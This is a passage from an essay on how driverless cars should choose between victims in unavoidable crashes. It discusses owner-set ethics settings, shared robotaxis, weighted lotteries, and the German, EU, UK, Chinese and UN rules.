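A cap works like a speed limit, a comparison that *Moral Decision Making* uses for rules that restrict individual freedom to protect the wider community. Deciding where to set the cap is harder. Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies* quotes Lin as saying that he wouldn't want his car to trade his life for one or two others, but that putting it above any number of victims "seems plain wrong". A weight of 2.5 for each passenger would fit that view, but it would also allow a car with two passengers to kill four pedestrians to save them. And if Gogoll and Müller are right about people's motives, most users will choose the highest weight allowed,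 so the cap will determine how most cars are set.

The cap that loses the fewest lives would let users favour themselves only when the same number of people would die either way. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest something close to this, giving occupants priority when the numbers are similar and otherwise saving the most lives. The cap also fits the second American survey, in which few participants thought a passenger should die to save a single pedestrian. The pedestrian still hasn't agreed to it, but the user's choice doesn't increase the number of deaths.

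Uncapped settings may still be defensible if they get many more people into driverless cars. On the figures used earlier, selfish settings that caused two extra deaths in each emergency would need to shift only a sixth of 1 percent of American miles to driverless cars to offset those deaths. Takaguchi and colleagues also consider offering a choice at first and imposing a common setting once driverless cars have replaced other cars. That might work, though people who bought a car because it would protect them could fairly complain when an update removed the protection.

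### Responsibility for a chosen victim

A manufacturer might hope that an ethics setting makes deaths the user's fault. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, thinks users should worry about that, since they may then be solely responsible. If a user sets her car to put her own life first, and months later it kills a cyclist to save her, she can't claim she panicked, any more than a designer could. She didn't choose that particular cyclist, but she decided calmly, in advance, that someone in his position should die instead of her.

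The objection is strongest when the setting distinguishes between kinds of victim. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* describes a possible menu that lets users give certain people priority, such as children on a crossing. Someone who selects that option also chooses to have the car hit adults instead. A setting that only weighs the user's safety against everyone else's doesn't require that choice.

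Contissa and colleagues think the law might excuse the egoist user. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger. It could cover a driver who stays on course to save himself, but might not cover a programmer, whose own life is not at risk. They argue that the knob may restore the defence because it gives the decision back to the person in danger, though that person might still have to pay compensation.

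The defence of necessity usually requires a present danger, but the user may have been safe at home when she set the knob. Contissa and colleagues say that choosing in advance removes the difference between staying and swerving. If the timing is decisive there, it is hard to see why it should leave the plea of necessity intact.

Users' responsibility for a choice isn't in itself a reason to deny them that choice. Takaguchi and colleagues think it may be valuable for people to take moral responsibility for how they use such machines. That seems right for users who understood what they were choosing, but many would probably tap through the menu without much thought so they could start driving. The manufacturer would also still share responsibility, just as a landlord who installs smoke alarms with an off switch shares the blame for a fire even if a tenant turned them off. The Conversation notes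 that people could still blame the manufacturer for offering the choice.

### Whose setting applies in a shared car

Everything so far assumes that a car has one user. In a robotaxi, the user could be the company that owns it, the person who booked it or everyone inside. Suppose a woman and a man who don't know each other share a robotaxi when its brakes fail. A wall blocks the way to the pavement, so the car can either hit a barrier and kill both passengers or stay on course and kill three pedestrians. She has set her knob to 0.9 and he has set his to 0.2. If the car averages the two settings, it uses 0.55. Hitting the barrier then scores 1.1 and staying on course scores 1.35, so the car chooses the lower score and hits the barrier. The car could instead give each passenger the weight he or she asked for. At 0.9, she counts as much as nine pedestrians, and at 0.2, he counts as much as a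 quarter of one. Together they outweigh the three pedestrians by 9.25 to 3, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrians. The man survives because of her setting, although he wanted to put others first.

A one-way setting has trouble here too. In the original case, where the car can reach the pavement, his altruist setting would send it into the barrier to spare the bystander, killing the woman beside him, who never agreed to it. The company could keep the car impartial unless every passenger had chosen to accept more risk. It would also need a rule for a child travelling alone, because the parents who booked her ride can hardly volunteer her to die for strangers.

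An empty robotaxi is a much simpler case because it has no passengers to protect and can hit the barrier. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push producers towards cars that protect their passengers, and a taxi firm choosing the default setting for occupied cars would face the same pressure. Someone taking a ten-minute ride will probably not change that default, so in practice the company would still decide whom its cars protect.

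## Common rules that ignore who the victims are

If neither users nor firms should decide whom a car protects, a regulator could give every car the same rule. People who disagree about whom to save may still agree about what should not matter. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for instance, can both accept that a car should ignore a pedestrian's income. The strategy is to agree first on what the car must ignore, then add a decision rule for the remaining choices.

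Choosing a decision rule is harder than agreeing to ignore who the victims are. The car in the brake-failure case has no personal details to ignore, so people who agree that it should ignore such details can still disagree about whether it should swerve.

### Four rules for three pedestrians and one bystander

Suppose again that the car can't reach the barrier, so it either stays on course and kills three pedestrians or swerves and kills one bystander. At least four rules ignore who these people are. The car could always stay on course, toss a fair coin, hold a lottery weighted by group size, or cause the fewest deaths.

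The weighted lottery gives each of the four people one ticket. If the car draws any of the three pedestrians' tickets, it swerves and saves all three. If it draws the bystander's, it stays on course. The philosopher Jens Timmermann has defended a similar procedure, which he calls the individualist lottery.

| Rule | Chance of swerving | Expected deaths | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Bystander's chance of survival |
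|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fewest deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all 15 of the yearly emergencies imagined earlier were like this one, staying on course would result in 45 deaths a year, the coin toss in an average of 30, the weighted lottery in an average of 22.5, and the rule of fewest deaths in 15.

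The two lotteries differ much more when the groups are very unequal. With $m$ people in the road and one on the pavement, the coin toss kills $(m+1)/2$ people on average, while the weighted lottery kills

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m+1}+1\cdot\frac{m}{m+1}=\frac{2m}{m+1}$$

which is always less than 2. If there are 99 people in the road, the coin toss kills 50 on average and the weighted lottery 1.98. So the weighted lottery never costs as much as one extra life per emergency on average, however large the crowd, although it still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all 99.

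### Why hold a lottery

Taurek would toss a coin because he did not think that numbers mattered. The philosopher John Broome gives a reason for lotteries that people who do care about numbers can accept. In a 1990 essay on fairness, he separates a person's claims, which are duties owed to that person, from all other reasons to give her something. He argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, such as the last dose of a drug, giving each an equal chance of getting it comes closest to satisfying their claims equally.

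All four people on the road seem to have an equal claim not to be killed. The coin toss gives each of them the same chance of surviving, while the rule of fewest deaths gives the bystander none. Broome thinks the good an unfair choice would do can outweigh fairness, so he doesn't conclude that the car should toss a coin. On his account, swerving could be the right policy and still be unfair to the bystander.

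His theory leaves open how many lives fairness is worth. Suppose that unfairness is proportional to the gap between the pedestrians' and the bystander's chances of survival, and that a gap of 1 is as bad as $f$ deaths. Counting both deaths and unfairness, the rule of fewest deaths is then as bad as $1+f$ deaths, the coin toss as bad as 2 and the weighted lottery as bad as $1.5+0.5f$. The car should always swerve if $f$ is below 1 and toss a coin if $f$ is above 1. The weighted lottery is never better than both of these rules, but it can be if large gaps are disproportionately unfair. If unfairness is proportional to the square of the gap, for example, the weighted lottery is as bad as $1.5+0.25f$ deaths, which is better than all three other rules when $f$ is between two thirds and 2.

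Tobey Scharding (2021) has a different objection to deciding by numbers alone, which is that killing the smaller group on that basis disrespects the humanity of the people in it. She proposes an algorithm that recognises everyone's interests, and says that it will probably kill fewer people but will not do so based on numbers alone. The weighted lottery fits that description because it kills the smaller group in three out of four emergencies like this one, but still gives the bystander a chance of surviving. The coin toss doesn't fit, since it is just as likely to kill the larger group.

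Someone could object that the weighted lottery relies on numbers too, because the bystander's chance of being saved is only 0.25 when three people are in the road and would be 0.5 if there were one. A defender can reply that the car never adds up the pedestrians' interests. It picks one person at random, saves her, and then saves anyone else it can. The reasoning does differ, but the bystander is still three times as likely to die as any of the pedestrians.

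### Objections to lotteries

The obvious objection to lotteries is that they cause avoidable deaths. Half the time, the coin toss kills three people when the car could have killed one. A lottery also makes someone less safe if she is equally likely to be any of the four people. Her chance of surviving is 75 percent under the rule of fewest deaths, 62.5 percent under the weighted lottery and 50 percent under the coin toss. She may also feel that a lottery is unnecessary because it was already a matter of chance that one person was on the pavement and three were in the road. This second argument is weaker for people who are usually on the pavement, because their position is not a matter of luck.

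Lotteries can also look like a way of evading responsibility. A firm might tell a widow that nobody decided her husband should die, because the choice was random. The firm would still have chosen to use a lottery and set its odds, and it would need to defend those odds just as it would need to defend a rule of always swerving. This objection shows that lotteries do not excuse whoever installs them, but not that lotteries are wrong. A firm that sincerely believed the four people had equal claims could at least give the family that reason.

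The timing of the draw matters too. A factory could toss a coin for each car and permanently install either "stay" or "swerve". Across the fleet, the average number of deaths would be the same as if each car tossed a coin during the emergency. But a bystander who meets a "swerve" car would no longer have any chance of being spared by the draw, and the car's passengers could find out which kind they are riding in. Drawing during the emergency avoids both problems but is harder to engineer. A planner that chooses a new path ten times a second would have to draw once and keep to the result. If it drew again each time, the car could start to swerve, turn back and hit people in both places.

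Random choice also makes the car unpredictable to the people in front of it. If pedestrians know that a car will keep to its lane, they know which way to jump. If this gives each of three pedestrians a chance $s$ of escaping, the expected number of deaths is $3(1-s)$, which is below 1 when $s$ is above two thirds. Staying on course could therefore save more lives than swerving, but only if pedestrians usually have time to react.

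### A mother and her child

Sometimes a single rule is not enough. In Paulo and colleagues' case of the mother and child, going straight kills both, swerving left kills the child, and swerving right kills the mother.

| Rule | Child's chance of survival | Mother's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random choice among all three actions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
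| Fewest deaths, with a coin toss for ties | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Staying on course is the worst rule for both victims, yet it is perfectly fair on Broome's account because it leaves their equal claims equally unsatisfied. Fairness therefore cannot be the only consideration. Even someone who opposes redirecting harm onto people who were safe has no reason to object to swerving here, because both victims are already in the car's path.

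A regulator could generalize the earlier remedy by first removing any action that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, and then tossing a coin. The ticket lottery gets the same result without a separate removal step. If the car draws the child's ticket, it rules out the two actions that would kill the child, leaving only swerving right.

This procedure removes no actions in the brake-failure case with the barrier back in reach, since each action is the only one that kills its victims. The coin flip becomes a three-way draw, which gives all six people a two-thirds chance of survival and kills two on average. The weighted lottery is harder to extend. One way is to draw people's tickets one at a time, ruling out any action that would kill the person drawn, until one action remains. Another is to weight each action by the number of people who would survive it.

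| Lottery | Stay on course | Hit the barrier | Swerve | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for each action | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| Weighted by number of survivors | 25% | 33% | 42% | 1.83 |
| Tickets drawn in turn | 15% | 27% | 58% | 1.57 |

Both weighted versions ignore who the victims are and give larger groups better odds, but the bystander's chance of dying is 42 percent under one and 58 percent under the other. A regulator who required "a weighted lottery" would therefore still need to specify which version.

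### The German rules

Germany was early to address these choices, publishing 20 rules in 2017 from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister had appointed. According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the rules give human life priority over property and make distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution "impermissible" in unavoidable accidents.

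The same rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable, and people involved in creating a mobility risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

These rules are hard to reconcile in the brake-failure case. Swerving reduces the number of deaths, but it offsets one person against three and sacrifices a bystander who had no part in the car's journey. If the pedestrians are also uninvolved, staying on course sacrifices them too, and the only option left is to hit the barrier. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but thought it reasonable to save as many as possible when several lives are already under immediate threat. That exception fits the mother and child well, since both are in danger from the start, but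 not the bystander, who is in danger only if the car swerves. The commission reported no full consensus on the matter and asked for more research.

In TUM's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission addresses an apparent conflict with a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save more people on the ground. The member replied that the people on the plane are real and identifiable, whereas general programming reduces casualties without anyone knowing who the victims will be.

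This is partly right, but the court was also judging a general rule. Parliament passed the law on hijacked planes before anybody knew who would be on board. A minister would still have had to give an order against particular passengers, and nobody gives such an order to a car. But the car's software still detects a particular man on the pavement and steers towards him, and it is doubtful whether the lack of a human order at that moment makes enough difference to him.

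Germany then turned part of this advice into law. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill behind the current provision, requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
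- If it must endanger one human life or another, it applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

All four rules for the pedestrians and the bystander satisfy the third requirement. The aim of reducing harm seems to favour causing the fewest deaths. But under the bill's official reasons, any legal treatment of dilemmas must also respect human dignity and the right to life, which may count against sacrificing the bystander. The reasons repeat the commission's ban on weighting by age, sex or constitution, but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another. The government said it didn't go further because any list of particular dilemmas would be incomplete, so an abstract rule seemed a better framework for programming.

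The Deutscher Bundestag bill leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. They must declare that their vehicles meet the requirements, and during a transitional period the licensing authority may rely on that declaration where it cannot yet test the vehicles. Owners must store data such as position, speed and acceleration after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The required data do not include manoeuvres that the software evaluated and rejected, so investigators might know that a car swerved but not what else it could have done. If a manoeuvre set by a human supervisor would endanger road users or uninvolved people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in the safest state it can. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), most recently amended in May 2026, also regulates approval and operation.

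Neither the law nor the commission's ban specifies what to do when the outcome is uncertain. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, restates the choice between three pedestrians and one in terms of individual probabilities. In her example, the person on the pavement has a 55 percent chance of dying if the car swerves, and the risk to each of the three in the road is left as an unknown. If each of the three has a 30 percent chance of dying when the car stays on course, staying kills 0.9 people on average and swerving kills 0.55, so a rule that minimises expected deaths favours swerving. But swerving exposes the person on the pavement to a 55 percent risk, while staying exposes nobody to more than 30 percent, so a rule that minimises the highest individual risk would keep the car on course. The two rules conflict whenever the risk to each of the three is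 between about 18 and 55 percent, and neither takes account of anyone's personal characteristics.

### European, British, Chinese and UN rules

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in unavoidable crashes might be impossible. It suggested that this behaviour could still be ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time, provided that the car aims for safer roads and more equality between categories of road user. The group also recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to make up for their greater vulnerability, so its approach is impartial between individuals but not between types of road user.

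The group's approach works better for deciding how much room to leave a cyclist than for deciding what to do when the brakes fail. It requires designers to correct unequal risks, but doesn't specify how many extra deaths they should accept to do so. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is closer to the German law. When risk to life is unavoidable, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics. It also forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than the protection of those inside. This rules out the egoist setting, but leaves open whether to hit the bystander or the pedestrians.

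Britain has no comparable rule so far. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which they will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, and none says how to choose between victims. The closest is the sixth, under which vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and minimise the potential for harm when risks occur. Under the fifth, vehicles should behave predictably, which would be hard to reconcile with a lottery.

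In the hypothetical choice between a narrow and a wide gap when overtaking cyclists, both gaps could be safer for everyone than human driving. The sixth principle's ban on disproportionate increases would then permit both, although the wide gap would minimise harm. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that the government expects to finish the full framework by late 2027, so the principles could still change.

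China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on driving automation on 23 July 2025. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that they give priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle. In unavoidable accidents, systems should "highly respect life" and actively seek to minimise harm. A designer could cite respect for life as a reason to spare the bystander and minimising harm as a reason to hit him. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) quotes Gong Ke, a member of the national committee's subcommittee on AI ethics, as saying that development must fully consider the public's values. That could lead Chinese designers back to the surveys on age, which would give them no stable answer to follow. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*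 reports that China plans to apply separate, binding standards from 1 July 2027, with requirements for risk manoeuvres and data recording.

The United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards has drafted a regulation that would require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to support that claim with tests and a structured safety case. In June 2026, the UK government said the regulation was awaiting adoption and expected it to take effect in early 2027. The standard is useful for judging how well a car avoids emergencies, but less useful for judging what it does during one, because competent and careful people disagree about whether to swerve.

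### Following existing traffic duties

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and his colleagues think designers should look to the duties drivers already have. Drivers must obey the traffic code and take reasonable care not to endanger others. Gerdes and his colleagues would let a car break a traffic rule to avoid a crash, for example by crossing a solid line to miss a cyclist who suddenly turns in front of it. But they would not let it avoid one collision by violating its duty of care to somebody else.

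Suppose three pedestrians run into the road against the lights, a man is on the pavement, and the car cannot stop in time. The car should brake as hard as it can and use any empty space, but it should not drive onto the pavement, because it owes the man a duty to stay off it. Kauppinen's account of liability gives the same result, but here the car needs to know only who had the right of way. It does not have to judge whether the pedestrians were reckless or had followed a misleading sign.

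The duties in this proposal are public, they apply to human drivers too, and legislatures can change them. They also give people on the pavement some assurance that cars will not be steered towards them to protect others. Someone who rejects the result can at least see which duties led to it, which is harder with a planner's private list of weights.

But traffic duties give the least guidance when the car cannot fulfil all of them. If the pedestrians in the brake-failure case are crossing on a green signal, the car has a duty to give way to them and a duty to the bystander to stay off the pavement. It can fulfil both only by hitting the barrier, and then it fails to protect its passengers. Traffic law mostly covers how drivers should avoid this position and how courts should decide who pays afterwards. A designer could say that staying in the lane is the least serious breach, but would have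 to justify that, since three people with the right of way would die.

The duties also vary for reasons largely unrelated to the value of anyone's life. A pedestrian who crosses against a red signal breaks the law in Germany but generally not in Britain. A rule that made his protection depend on that offence would treat the same act differently in the two countries. Like Kauppinen's account, the proposal also leaves open how many careless people in the road would outweigh one person on the pavement.

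### Whether ignoring people's characteristics is neutral

Ignoring personal characteristics is not neutral between moral views. A rule that ignores age conflicts with both the fair-innings argument and the aim of saving as many years of life as possible. It fits the view that all people have an equal claim to life, however many years they have left.

The ban on considering victims' personal characteristics is much more controversial for age than for gender or status. Few moral theories give a car any reason to prefer rich people to poor ones, and the surveys found large majorities for ignoring gender and status. But serious theories differ on age, and the survey results conflict. A regulator may be right to ban the use of both age and gender, but can't defend both bans by claiming that everyone already agrees with them.

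It is also unclear what counts as a personal characteristic. Being a passenger, riding a bicycle, wearing a helmet and having crossed illegally are all facts about a person, though most official lists leave them out. Pregnancy is a physical condition, but people who count a fetus as a second victim will say that pregnancy affects the number of deaths. People could therefore agree to count victims and ignore everything else about them, and still disagree about that case.

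A further problem is that personal characteristics such as age help predict who will survive a crash. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed. An elderly man would have a 60 percent chance of dying and a young woman a 30 percent chance. A car that values their lives equally and minimises expected deaths will always hit the woman. If it may not use age at all, it has to treat both risks as 45 percent and choose at random, which kills 15 more people on average in every 100 such crashes. The German provision forbids weighting by personal characteristics, but leaves unclear whether that includes using age to predict injuries. Forbidding such predictions would protect the young woman from being hit because of her age, but more people would die.

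A regulator can defend a ban on considering age without relying on Kantian ethics. Sensors misjudge people's ages, better information would require collecting personal data, and old people have to share the streets with these machines. Those are good reasons not to distinguish a 60-year-old from a 70-year-old. They are weaker when a car must choose between a small child and a grown man and its sensors can clearly tell them apart. To justify choosing at random in that case, the regulator has to argue that the child and the man have equal claims to be saved, and many thoughtful people believe they do not.
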